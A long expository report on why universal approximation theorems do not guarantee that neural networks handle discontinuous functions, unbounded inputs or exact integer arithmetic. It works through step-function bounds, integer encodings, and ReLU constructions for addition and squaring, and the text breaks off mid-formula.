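# Why the Universal Approximation Theorem does not cover discontinuous functions, unbounded inputs and exact integer arithmetic

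## What the universal approximation theorems say and assume

The universal approximation theorems are mathematical results about artificial neural networks. Each theorem covers one type of network and a broad class of functions. A large enough network of that type can approximate any function in the class as closely as desired. The best-known versions, from 1989 to 1993, cover continuous functions, which have no jumps, on a compact set of inputs. In ordinary space, a compact set is bounded and contains its boundary, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.

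Whether the universal approximation theorems cover whole-number arithmetic depends on their exact wording and on how the numbers enter the network. The theorems are popularly summarized as saying that a neural network can compute anything, but arithmetic seems to fall outside them for two reasons. It has jumps, since a carry switches on when the sum of two digits reaches ten and a remainder drops back to zero at every multiple of the divisor. Its inputs are also unbounded, since there is no largest whole number.

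The question of what networks can represent is older than the universal approximation theorems. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) goes back to the perceptron of 1958, a single unit that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. No perceptron can compute "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1, because no straight line separates the two input pairs with answer 1 from the two with answer 0. Exclusive or is the same as adding two bits without the carry, so one of the early obstacles was a piece of arithmetic. A layer of several units between input and output removes this obstacle.

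### Networks with one hidden layer

Such an intermediate layer is a hidden layer, and the classical theorems need only one. A network with m hidden units and a single output computes

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Here x is the list of input numbers, and training adjusts the weights w_j, the biases b_j and the output weights a_j. Unit j computes the weighted sum w_j·x, adds b_j and applies the activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function that all the units share. The network's output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by its output weight a_j.

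Three choices of σ recur in this report. The threshold function is 0 for negative arguments and 1 otherwise. If x is the sum of two decimal digits, a single threshold unit computes the carry as σ(x − 10), which is 1 when x is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), increases smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU is max(z, 0), and networks that use it compute continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces.

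### The results of 1989, 1991 and 1993

In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) used squashing functions, which are activations that never decrease and that tend to 0 as the input goes to minus infinity and to 1 as it goes to plus infinity. The threshold function and the sigmoid both qualify, so the activation can be discontinuous. Their main theorem has two parts, which cover different target functions and measure closeness differently.

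One part of the theorem concerns uniform error, the largest error over all inputs considered. For any continuous function f, compact set K of inputs and tolerance ε > 0, some network F with one hidden layer satisfies |F(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in K.

The other half does not require f to be continuous or the inputs to be bounded, but its conclusion is weaker. It covers every measurable function, a class that includes almost any function met in practice. It also assumes a probability distribution over the inputs, which may extend over the whole of space. For every ε > 0, some network is within ε of f except on a set of inputs with total probability below ε, where the error can be any size.

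Hornik and colleagues also proved that a network with n hidden units can exactly match any n values at n distinct points, if the activation attains 0 and 1. Suppose the points lie on a line, in the order x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and f(xₖ) is the value required at xₖ. The first unit is on everywhere and contributes f(x₁). Each later unit k turns on between xₖ₋₁ and xₖ and contributes the difference f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁). At xₖ, the first k units are on, and their contributions add up to f(xₖ). For points in more dimensions, one first projects them onto a line on which no two coincide.

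Two years later Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the squashing shape does not matter. For uniform error on compact sets, any continuous, bounded and non-constant activation will do. For average error, the activation need only be bounded and non-constant. Average error here means

$$\left(\int |f(x)-F(x)|^p\,d\mu(x)\right)^{1/p},$$

where μ is the distribution of inputs and p is at least 1; the choice p = 2 gives the familiar root-mean-square error. The distribution may be any finite measure on the whole of space. The target f may jump, but the average of |f|^p under μ must itself be finite.

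ReLU is unbounded, so these conditions leave it out. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, found the exact dividing line. For an activation that is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval, networks with one hidden layer approximate every continuous function uniformly on every compact set if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. The "only if" direction is easy to see. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most k, and so does any weighted sum of them, however many there are. The biases matter too. With σ = sin and no biases, a network on one input can produce only odd functions, and these cannot come close to the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1. (Leshno and colleagues also restate Hornik's theorem on average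 error with a "bounded" activation. The 1991 paper prints "unbounded" at that point, against its own abstract and proof.)

Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, covers ReLU networks by noting that the difference of two shifted ReLUs is bounded. ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, which is one of the squashing functions that Hornik and colleagues list. The 1989 results therefore also hold for ReLU networks, with two ReLU units in place of each squashing unit.

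| Source | Activation | Target function | Inputs | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornik and colleagues | any squashing function | continuous | any compact set | uniform error below ε |
| Hornik and colleagues | any squashing function | measurable | whole space, fixed distribution | errors above ε have probability below ε |
| Hornik and colleagues | squashing function that attains 0 and 1 | any | n points | exact, with n units |
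| Hornik | bounded, non-constant | finite average of \|f\|^p | whole space, fixed distribution | average error below ε |
| Leshno and colleagues | anything but a polynomial, within a broad class | continuous | any compact set | uniform error below ε |

### Why the inputs must form a compact set

Continuity is a local property. At each point x, and for each ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that moving the input by less than δ changes the output by less than ε. This δ may differ from point to point. For f(x) = x² and ε = 0.1, δ can be about 0.05 near x = 1 but only about 0.00005 near x = 1,000, and it keeps shrinking as x grows, so no single δ works on the whole line.

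A continuous function on a compact set is bounded, and for each ε the same δ works at every point, a property called uniform continuity. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, identifies uniform continuity as the basic fact behind many constructive proofs of universal approximation. The set must contain its boundary as well as be bounded. For example, 1/x is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1 but grows without limit as x approaches the missing endpoint, 0.

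Because a single δ works across the whole interval, finitely many pieces shorter than δ cover it. Replacing the function by a constant on each piece gives a staircase, which can be built from threshold units, one for each step. If the function has a Lipschitz constant C, the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input, the number of units can be calculated. Mukherjee and Talukdar prove that on the interval from 0 to 1, C/ε threshold units, rounded up, are enough for uniform error ε. Each step has width at most ε/C, so the function can change by at most C × ε/C = ε within it. Sutherland (2025) gives the same proof in the course notes *Universal Approximation* and adds that fewer units can be used where the function is nearly flat.

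If the inputs run from 0 to M, substituting x = Mt gives a function of t on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant CM, so the number of units becomes CM/ε. For f(x) = x, with C = 1 and a tolerance of 0.25, inputs up to 100 take 400 units, inputs up to a million take four million, and no finite number is enough for all x ≥ 0. This growth is unavoidable with threshold units, because m of them produce at most m + 1 constant pieces on a line. One piece therefore has length at least M/(m + 1), and the error somewhere on it is at least half that length. With another activation the growth can disappear, since a single ReLU unit computes x exactly for every x ≥ 0. The general staircase proof needs CM/ε units to handle an arbitrary Lipschitz function, but a particular function may need far fewer.

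With more than one input, the pieces become cells of a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zhao gives it as on the order of (C/ε)^d for d inputs between 0 and 1. For two inputs up to M, this becomes (CM/ε)², so the constants that gave 400 steps for one input give 160,000 cells for two.

The tolerance ε does not by itself prevent exact integer arithmetic, because the network's output can be rounded. If the correct answer is an integer and the network's error is less than one half, rounding to the nearest integer gives the exact answer. The error must stay below one half on every input, but it need not approach zero.

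### The network comes last

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define universal approximation to mean that for every tolerance, every compact set and every continuous function, there exists a network with error below the tolerance on that set. The network is chosen last, so it may depend on the tolerance, the set and the function. Hornik shows this dependence by writing the approximating function as g(f, X, ε), where X is the set of inputs.

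The theorems imply that for every M, some network is accurate on all inputs up to M. Reversing the order gives the much stronger claim that a single network is accurate on all inputs up to M, for every M. This does not follow, just as the fact that every number has a larger one does not mean that some number is larger than every number.

Petersen and Zech use a sequence of networks to show how much the weaker statement covers. For each n, the network Fₙ stays within 1/n of the target on all inputs between −n and n. On any bounded set, the error therefore goes to zero as n grows. But the error of each Fₙ can be arbitrarily large just outside its range, and Fₙ and Fₙ₊₁ need not share any weights. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) opens by stating that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function only when the inputs stay within a bound fixed in advance. The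 later discussion of the odd-even function includes a theorem about which functions networks can approximate on the whole line.

For arithmetic, this means the theorems may supply one network for numbers up to a thousand and a different, larger one for numbers up to a million. They give no reason to expect a single network to add or divide numbers of every size, as the methods taught in school do.

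### Three ways to feed an integer to a network

Whether an arithmetic task is continuous or bounded depends on how the integer enters the network. A magnitude input is the integer as one real number, so 427 enters as 427. A scaled input is the integer divided by the largest allowed value, so with a limit of 1,000, 427 enters as 0.427. A digit input is a sequence of digits or tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), such as 4, 2, 7.

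When integers are given as magnitudes, the possible inputs are isolated points, with neighboring points 1 apart. Every function on such a set is continuous. Continuity at n requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that all inputs within δ of n have outputs within ε of f(n). With δ = 1/2, this always holds, because the only input within δ of n is n itself. The odd-even function, which indicates whether an integer is odd, is therefore continuous on the whole numbers, and so is any function that gives the remainder on division by a fixed whole number.

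A function defined only on the integers, such as parity, has jumps only if we choose to extend it to the real numbers in a way that creates them. Extending parity by asking whether the integer part of x is odd creates a jump at every whole number, but connecting its values at the integers with straight lines gives a continuous zigzag that agrees with it on every integer. For magnitude inputs, the obstacle is therefore that the numbers have no upper limit. If the inputs are restricted to the integers from 0 to N, they form a finite set, which is compact. The theorems then apply in full, and the exact-fit result of 1989 gives a network with N + 1 units and no error.

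Scaling keeps every input between 0 and 1 however large N is, but it makes the function steeper. Neighbouring integers are now only 1/N apart, so the zigzag climbs at rate N instead of 1, and this rate has no upper limit as N grows. Scaling raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to N and shortens the interval from length N to length 1, so the staircase count is still N/ε.

When numbers are entered digit by digit, the pairs of n-digit numbers form a finite set of 10^(2n) points in a space with 2n coordinates, so for a fixed n addition is again a continuous function on a compact set. The exact-fit result also covers this case, but it uses one unit per input, which comes to 10^20 units for ten-digit numbers. Far smaller networks may do the same job. Longer numbers add new coordinates rather than extending the range of existing ones, and the classical theorems fix the number of coordinates in advance.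 A network built for ten-digit numbers therefore has no input for an eleventh digit. The question of whether a network can add numbers of every length only makes sense for a type of network that accepts sequences of every length, such as the transformer, which is used in language models.

### Why average error escapes both obstacles

The theorems about average error assume neither continuity nor bounded inputs, because a network can be badly wrong on rare inputs without raising the average error much.

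Sutherland shows this for a jump, using a target that is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise. A continuous ramp approximates the target by staying at 0 up to x = 0, rising to 1 at x = s, and remaining there. The two functions differ only between 0 and s, and the probability of that interval goes to zero as s shrinks, whatever the distribution of inputs. The uniform error does not improve as s shrinks, and no continuous function can get it below 1/2 at a jump of height 1.

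Unbounded inputs can be handled for a similar reason. Every real number lies between −M and M once M is large enough, so under any fixed distribution, one can choose M so that inputs outside this interval have total probability below any given ε > 0. Errors on those inputs then have little effect on the average error, at least for a bounded target like the odd-even function. For a target f that grows, such as a product, large values must also be rare enough for the average to be finite, which is why Hornik's theorem requires |f|^p to have a finite average.

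Hornik and colleagues handle discontinuous targets and unbounded inputs in one proof. Lusin's theorem gives a compact set of probability above 1 − ε/2 on which even a discontinuous target is continuous. Tietze's theorem extends the function from that set to a continuous function on the whole space. The uniform theorem then gives a network within ε of the extension on a second compact set, also of probability above 1 − ε/2. On the overlap, which has probability above 1 − ε, the network is within ε of the original target. Hornik and colleagues note that the uniform theorem applies to any compact set chosen in advance, whereas this result requires a specially chosen set.

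A network can have a small average error and still be wrong on infinitely many integers. Suppose whole numbers are drawn at random, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2, and so on. The numbers from 0 to 9 then have a total probability of 1023/1024. A network with ten threshold units can exactly reproduce the odd-even function, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers, on those ten numbers. Beyond 9 its output stays at 1, since 9 is odd, so it is wrong on every even number from 10 upwards. Its average error is below 0.001 because those numbers are rarely drawn.

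No distribution gives all whole numbers the same probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. "Correct on average over all integers" therefore has no meaning until someone picks a distribution, and every distribution makes very large numbers very rare. Testing on longer numbers than before changes the distribution, and a guarantee for the old distribution does not apply to the new one.

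### The argument that arithmetic lies outside the theorem

The universal approximation theorem covers continuous functions on compact sets. In *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey of theoretical limits, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that addition meets neither condition. First, addition jumps at the carries. Position i produces a carry when aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ₋₁ ≥ 10, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits and cᵢ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. Near that boundary, a small change in one digit flips the carry and can change the digits after it. Second, the domain of addition is unbounded, since numbers can be of any length. They conclude that a transformer that has learned to interpolate smoothly has no guarantee that its largest error will stay under control as inputs get longer. They add that the average error may be small while the worst-case error stays large,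 so that a model gives many exact answers and a few catastrophic ones.

The objection about unbounded inputs is stronger than the one about discontinuity, but it applies only to the set of numbers of all lengths. For any fixed number of digits, there are finitely many inputs. Digits change in whole units, so a sum of 9 produces no carry, a sum of 10 does, and no input gives a sum in between. The objection about discontinuity treats digits as real numbers that can come arbitrarily close to the point where a carry begins.

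The universal approximation theorems still give no guarantee for numbers of unlimited length. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that a wider network or a larger dataset cannot overcome the growth of errors over many steps. They base this on an upper bound of L^k ε on the error after k steps, with L above 1. A network with no error also satisfies this bound, so it does not show that errors grow.

When a function or domain fails a universal approximation theorem's conditions, the theorem leaves open whether a network can approximate the function there. For example, a single ReLU unit exactly equals x on the unbounded set x ≥ 0, and a single threshold unit exactly equals a jump, though neither case meets the standard theorem's conditions. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) read the theorem's limits this way in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they argue that artificial general intelligence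 is mathematically impossible. Some of their opponents cite universal approximation against them. They reply that the theorem cannot refute their thesis because it establishes only that approximating networks exist, and only for fixed functions on compact domains. The reply is fair on this point, but it does not support the thesis itself, which they defend on other grounds.

Showing that approximation is impossible requires a separate proof that every network of a stated type must err by at least a stated amount on some input. In the early literature, Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Their theorems support that list for inputs from a compact set or a fixed distribution, but the list is incomplete for a network that has to be right on every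 whole number, because there may be no such network of the chosen type at any size.

Training can also fail to find a good network that exists. Leshno and colleagues explicitly do not address learning, and Zhao warns against confusing three properties: that a class of networks is universal, that it approximates a given target at moderate size, and that training finds the approximation from data. The third can fail even when the first two hold. Sutherland notes that choosing the best weights under squared error is NP-hard even for a single ReLU unit, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. If a trained network gets a long sum wrong, that does not by itself show whether a better network exists.

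## A single threshold, and why a continuous network cannot copy a jump

The simplest function with a jump is the threshold function, written H(x). Every comparison of two numbers and every carry in arithmetic contains it in some form. A network with continuous activations cannot equal H, because sums and compositions of continuous functions are continuous. Its uniform error in approximating H is at least 1/2, however large the network.

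### The bound of one half

Hornik's 1991 paper contains the counterexample. Its target function equals 0 for x between −1 and 0, equals 1 for x between 0 and 1, and is undefined at 0. Any continuous function g on the line has some value c at 0, and g(x) approaches c as x approaches 0. The error therefore approaches |c| from the left, where the target is 0, and |1 − c| from the right, where the target is 1. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2.

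The constant function 1/2 attains this bound, and so does a very steep sigmoid centered on the threshold. A close imitation of the step and a function that ignores its input therefore have the same uniform error. For a jump of height J, the same argument gives a bound of J/2.

The universal approximation theorem requires a continuous target on a compact domain, and the threshold at 0 violates one of these conditions. On the closed interval from −1 to 1, the domain is compact, but the target jumps at 0. If 0 is left out, the target is continuous wherever it is defined, but the domain is not compact because it lacks a boundary point. In both cases, a continuous network's worst-case error is at least 1/2.

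A sigmoid centered at 0 differs from H by less than 1/2 at every x except 0, so rounding its output gives H exactly at all those points. But rounding is itself a threshold function, so this only moves the jump from the network to the rounding step, which must then separate outputs such as 0.4999999 and 0.5000001.

A network with a continuous activation cannot copy a jump, but a single threshold unit computes H by definition. *Neural networks with linear threshold activations* (2021) proves that one hidden layer of such units computes every piecewise constant function of one variable exactly. With two or more inputs, some piecewise constant functions need a second hidden layer, and two layers are always enough. For example, one layer cannot compute the function that is 1 inside a square and 0 outside, because each unit jumps along an entire straight line, while the function jumps only along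 the square's four edges.

### Smoothing and steepening

The usual continuous substitute for H is s(kx), where s is the sigmoid and k > 0 sets its steepness. A small k gives a smooth curve that is wrong over a wide region, and a large k gives a steep curve that is wrong over a narrow one. The total area between the curve and the step is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|H(x)-s(kx)|\,dx = 2\int_{-\infty}^{0}\frac{dx}{1+e^{-kx}} = \frac{2}{k}\Big[\ln(1+e^{kx})\Big]_{-\infty}^{0}=\frac{2\ln 2}{k}.$$

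Doubling k halves this area, so the average error can be made as small as we like, while the uniform error stays at 1/2. But increasing k also makes the curve steeper. The sigmoid's derivative, s(1 − s), has its maximum of 1/4 at 0, so s(kx) has slope k/4 at the threshold. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2026), in *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, verified these facts about the sigmoid with the proof assistant Isabelle.

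Uniform error does become small if no input falls too close to the threshold. Suppose every input is at least a distance d from it; this distance is the gap. The error is largest at the inputs nearest the threshold, where it equals 1/(1 + e^(kd)). For this to be at most ε, with ε below 1/2, the steepness must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With d = 1/2, an error of 0.1 needs k of about 4.4, an error of 0.01 about 9.2, and an error of 0.0001 about 18.4. Each further tenfold reduction in error adds only about 4.6 to k, but halving the gap d doubles k.

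The logarithm comes from the sigmoid's tails, which approach 0 and 1 exponentially fast. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, also cover activations that approach the step more slowly, with an error of up to C/|t| at distance t. They use a steepness of 4C/(εδ) to build a function that is nearly 1 on an interval and nearly 0 outside it, except in a band of width δ at each end. With C = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the steepness is 400. With the sigmoid, about 11 is enough for the same δ and ε.

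Bryant and colleagues use steep sigmoids to prove universal approximation for continuous functions on an interval, which is consistent with the bound of one half. Their network is a staircase with one sigmoid per step, and near its threshold each sigmoid is off by about half the height of its step. When the target is continuous and the steps are close together, the steps are short, so these errors are small. H needs a step of height 1, and dividing it into smaller steps at the same place still leaves an error of about one half.

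A plot of s(100x) still looks very much like a step, because we overlook small sideways shifts when we compare curves by eye. Uniform error measures only the vertical gap between the curves at each x. The Hausdorff distance takes sideways closeness into account as well. It is the largest distance from a point on either graph to the nearest point on the other, with the jump drawn as a vertical line. If distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, the Hausdorff distance between s(100x) and the step is about 0.034, and for s(kx) it tends to 0 as k grows.

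Replacing the jump with a ramp lowers the uniform error but does not eliminate it. *On the Approximation of the Cut Function by Smooth Sigmoid Functions* proves that the best sigmoid approximation to such a ramp has the same uniform error however steep the ramp is. A sigmoid with the same central slope as the ramp differs from it by 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, at the corners. Making both curves steeper by the same factor compresses them horizontally but leaves the vertical gap between them unchanged.

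Replacing every step with a smooth curve is harder in a network with several threshold layers, because a small error in one layer can push a unit in the next across its threshold. *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks* (2020) therefore requires each layer to converge in a way that guarantees convergence in the next. Under that condition, the smoothed networks converge to the original one at each point, though still not uniformly.

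### What steepness costs

Near the threshold, a small input error η changes the output of s(kx) by about kη/4. Slopes multiply from layer to layer, so the effect can build up. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), which describes a language model whose units output 0 or 1, gives a peak slope of 2.5 for a sigmoid with k = 10. In the worst case, ten such layers would amplify a small change by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The paper discusses the training signal that passes backward through the layers, but the same slopes also multiply errors going forward in a network that computes its outputs with this sigmoid.

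Training also has the opposite problem, a gradient that is too small. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the output responds to it, but the derivative of a hard step is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. As *Learning While Inferring* (2026) explains, no useful gradient therefore passes back through the step. A steep sigmoid is almost as bad, since the slope of s(100x) is 25 at the threshold but only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at a distance of 1/2.

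A common remedy is the surrogate gradient. The network computes with the hard step, but training replaces the step's derivative with the slope of a smooth curve. In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the curve's steepness. They used a slope of 1/(1 + k|x|)² at distance x from the threshold and varied k from 1 to 100. At a distance of 0.1, the slope is about 0.83 for k = 1 and 0.008 for k = 100.

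In a test network with four layers of 64 units, steep surrogates restricted the gradient to a narrow range of inputs, and it faded as it passed through the layers. Shallow surrogates carried the gradient further, but its direction was less reliable. Deep in the network, their updates had almost no agreement with those for k = 100, which served as the reference because the hard step has no true gradient. The slope hardly mattered in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, shallower or gradually changing slopes improved performance by a factor of 2.1.

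One can also keep gradients away from the jump. *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions* (2020) adds a discontinuous unit to an ordinary network and trains the parts separately, so that no gradient has to pass through that unit. The model can approximate a large class of discontinuous functions uniformly. *Exact Representation of Piecewise Polynomial Finite Element Functions by Two-Hidden-Layer Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses no gradient training and calculates the hidden weights from the target's geometry and degree, and the output weights by linear algebra. Both methods require someone to build the discontinuity into the network's design or to know the target in advance.

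### Integers leave a gap

None of this steepness is necessary when the inputs are whole numbers. Consider the question "is x at least 1?" and the ramp built earlier from two ReLU units,

$$r(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The ramp equals 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1, and 427 − 426 = 1 at x = 427. At every negative integer both terms are 0. The ramp therefore gives the exact answer for every integer, however large. It differs from the step only between 0 and 1, where there are no integers. Similarly, ReLU(x − 9) − ReLU(x − 10) gives the carry when x is the sum of two digits.

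For integers, "at least 1" means the same as "greater than 1/2", so the threshold can be 1/2, where the gap d to the nearest integer is 1/2. In general, a function that is exact on both sides must rise by 1 across a distance of 2d, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/(2d). The ramp r has slope 1, which is the minimum for d = 1/2.

A steeper ramp tolerates more noise in inputs that stay away from the threshold, but amplifies noise in inputs near it. The function ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2), which has slope 2, is exactly 0 up to x = 1/4 and exactly 1 from x = 3/4, so it removes any input error of up to 1/4. Tolerating an error of up to η on each side takes a slope of 1/(2(d − η)). The sigmoid also tolerates some noise. With d = 1/2 and k = 9.2, an input error of 0.1 toward the threshold raises the output error from about 0.01 to 0.025.

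### Scaling makes the gap shrink

The gap of 1/2 assumes that the network receives the integers unscaled. If n-digit integers are first divided by 10ⁿ, a threshold midway between two neighbors is only 10⁻ⁿ/2 from each.

To test whether the integer is at least half the limit when n = 3, the network must output 0 for 499 (input 0.499) and 1 for 500 (input 0.5). The function ReLU(1000t − 499) − ReLU(1000t − 500) does this exactly, with a slope of 1,000 between the two inputs. For n = 10, the nearest inputs are 0.4999999999 and 0.5, so the same construction has a slope of ten billion.

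| Input | Gap | Slope of the exact ramp | k for a sigmoid error of 0.01 | Sigmoid's slope at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, any size | 0.5 | 1 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Scaled, n = 3 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 9,200 | 2,300 |
| Scaled, n = 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |

Each additional digit multiplies the slope by ten. Other continuous activations have the same problem, since a network with error at most ε on both neighbors must rise by at least 1 − 2ε between them. With an allowed error of 0.25, the ten-digit case requires a slope of at least five billion. The network can build up this slope over several layers, for example ten layers that each multiply by ten, but its overall slope is the same. An input error of 10⁻¹⁰ is then enough to turn one integer into its neighbor.

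Scaling therefore replaces an unbounded domain with an unbounded slope. An exact ReLU network exists for any fixed n, but no single continuous network is exact for all n, because the inputs 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on come arbitrarily close to 0.5. The proof of the one-half bound applies unchanged to these inputs, so every continuous function has uniform error at least 1/2 on them. With magnitude inputs, by contrast, changing the limit changes only the biases, and the slope can stay at 1.

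### First bits and codes with gaps

The same difficulty arises when a network has to extract the binary digits of a number. The first bit after the point of a number between 0 and 1 is 1 if the number is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2025), in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, point out that no ReLU network can compute this bit for every real number in the interval. The numbers 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε have different first bits however small ε is, but the network's outputs for them approach each other as ε shrinks. Feeding a network's output back into it a bounded number of times does not help, because the resulting function still has a finite Lipschitz constant.

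Networks with discontinuous activations can read digits easily. In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) use the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. For example, the tens digit of 427 is the floor of 42.7 minus ten times the floor of 4.27, or 42 − 40 = 2. Their networks store approximate values of a continuous target as the digits of one huge integer and look up the digit for the current input. With two inputs, three hidden units are enough for any accuracy. Cheng, Wang and Wang also prove that no continuous activation achieves this in uniform error with three units, although one does in average error. The integer reached about ten million bits in their tests, and they present the construction as a result about representation, not a training method.

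To stay with ReLU, one can change how the number is written. Bournez and colleagues use a code from earlier work on simulating computers with neural networks. It writes the bits x₁, x₂, …, xₙ as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1:

$$\bar{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2x_i+1)\,4^{-i}.$$

The code lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if the first bit is 0, and between 3/4 and 1 if it is 1. No code falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so a ramp placed there, ReLU(4x̄ − 2) − ReLU(4x̄ − 3), gives the first bit exactly. The ramp's slope is 4 for bit strings of any length.

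As ordinary binary fractions, the strings 0111 and 1000 are 0.4375 and 0.5, only 1/16 apart, and longer pairs of this form are even closer. The base-4 code maps 0111 and 1000 to about 0.496 and 0.832, and it always keeps strings with different first bits at least 1/4 apart.

To read the next bit, the network multiplies the code by 4 and subtracts its first digit. For 0111 this gives 4 × 0.49609375 − 1 = 0.984375, which is the code for 111, and the same ramp then reads its first bit. Each stage has a fixed slope, but the slopes multiply, so the slope from the original input to the nth bit is 4ⁿ. The code removes the discontinuity from each step, but longer strings still need more steps and more precise inputs.

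Bournez and colleagues generalize this idea into a method for building networks from programs. A program may use linear assignments, loops and conditions of the form "x is at least β". One ReLU network, applied repeatedly, can carry out the program if all intermediate values stay between −1 and 2 and, for each condition, x never falls in some interval just below β. The number of repetitions is proportional to the program's running time.

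Bournez and colleagues construct a ReLU network that converts a binary fraction with p bits into the base-4 code after p² repetitions, given 1/2ᵖ as an additional input. The network is exact for every p-bit fraction and tolerates small input errors, but it cannot be right for every real number, because a continuous function cannot jump from one code to the next. They therefore run two converters, one on an input shifted by half the distance between neighboring p-bit fractions. At least one of the two always returns the code of a fraction within 1/2ᵖ of the input, and an extra output signals possible errors. Liu and colleagues similarly combine networks on shifted grids, giving each network zero weight where it is unreliable.

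Both devices work because the final target is continuous, so a nearby number is as good as the exact one. They do not recover the first bit of an arbitrary real number, because two neighboring fractions can have different first bits. For integers with a fixed number of bits, the gap between neighboring values makes the conversion exact and the second converter unnecessary.

Even with a gap in the inputs, a ReLU network cannot copy a jump whose height has no limit. Bournez and colleagues give the example of a function that returns x when a bit y is 0 and 2x when y is 1. For x between 0 and 1, x + ReLU(x + y − 1) computes it exactly. For x between 0 and M, x + ReLU(x + M(y − 1)) does the same with a weight of M. No ReLU network is exact for all x ≥ 0, because changing y from 0 to 1 must raise the output by x, while the network's Lipschitz constant puts a fixed limit on that change.

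## Adding and multiplying numbers of any size

No ReLU network can compute, for all x ≥ 0, the function that returns x when y is 0 and 2x when y is 1. This function is a form of multiplication, since it equals x(1 + y). Addition does not have this problem. When the inputs are given as magnitudes, both operations are continuous for all pairs (x, y), but they differ in how fast they grow.

### Addition is exact everywhere

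Two ReLU units add any two real numbers:

$$x+y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y).$$

For 427 and 38, the two units give 465 and 0, and the network subtracts the second value from the first to output 465. For −427 and 38, the units give 0 and 389, so the output is −389. Petersen and Zech use the same identity to pass a number unchanged through any number of ReLU layers. The network adds every pair of real numbers exactly, so an unbounded domain does not by itself cause error.

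A network with bounded units cannot add numbers of any size. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid network's output cannot exceed some bound B that depends on its output weights. When x + y = B + 1,000, the error is at least 1,000, and it grows without limit as x + y does.

### Multiplication outgrows every ReLU network

A network that can multiply any two numbers can also square any number, because xy = x² when y = x. With y = x, a ReLU network is a function of one variable with finitely many linear pieces. The last piece extends forever, so for all large enough x the network equals ax + b, where a and b are fixed. Its error there is x² − ax − b, which tends to infinity as x grows. A larger network can start its last piece at a larger x and make it steeper, but x² eventually outgrows any straight line. Networks of bounded units also fail, because their output never exceeds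 some fixed number B, so the error is at least x² − B.

If the inputs stop at M, a good network exists, and the question becomes how large it must be. Suppose it only has to square the integers from 0 to M, and we round its output. Consider three consecutive integers n − 1, n and n + 1 on the same linear piece ℓ. A linear function satisfies ℓ(n − 1) − 2ℓ(n) + ℓ(n + 1) = 0. For squares the same combination, called the second difference, is (n − 1)² − 2n² + (n + 1)² = 2. The errors e(x) = x² − ℓ(x) therefore satisfy

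$$e(n-1)-2e(n)+e(n+1)=2.$$

If all three errors were smaller than 1/2 in size, the left side would be less than 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2. At least one error is therefore 1/2 or more, so rounding may give the wrong integer. The line 2nx − n² + 1/2 misses all three squares by exactly 1/2, so 1/2 is the best possible bound.

Each linear piece can thus be correct at no more than two integers, so the network needs at least (M + 1)/2 pieces. For M = 1,000,000, that is 500,001 pieces. Along a line, m ReLU units in one hidden layer produce at most m bends and m + 1 pieces, so the layer needs at least 500,000 units. A network that multiplies all pairs up to a million needs at least as many units, since it must also be right when x = y.

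For squaring, one more unit is enough. The function

$$S(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+4\sum_{k=1}^{500{,}000}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-2k+\tfrac12\right)$$

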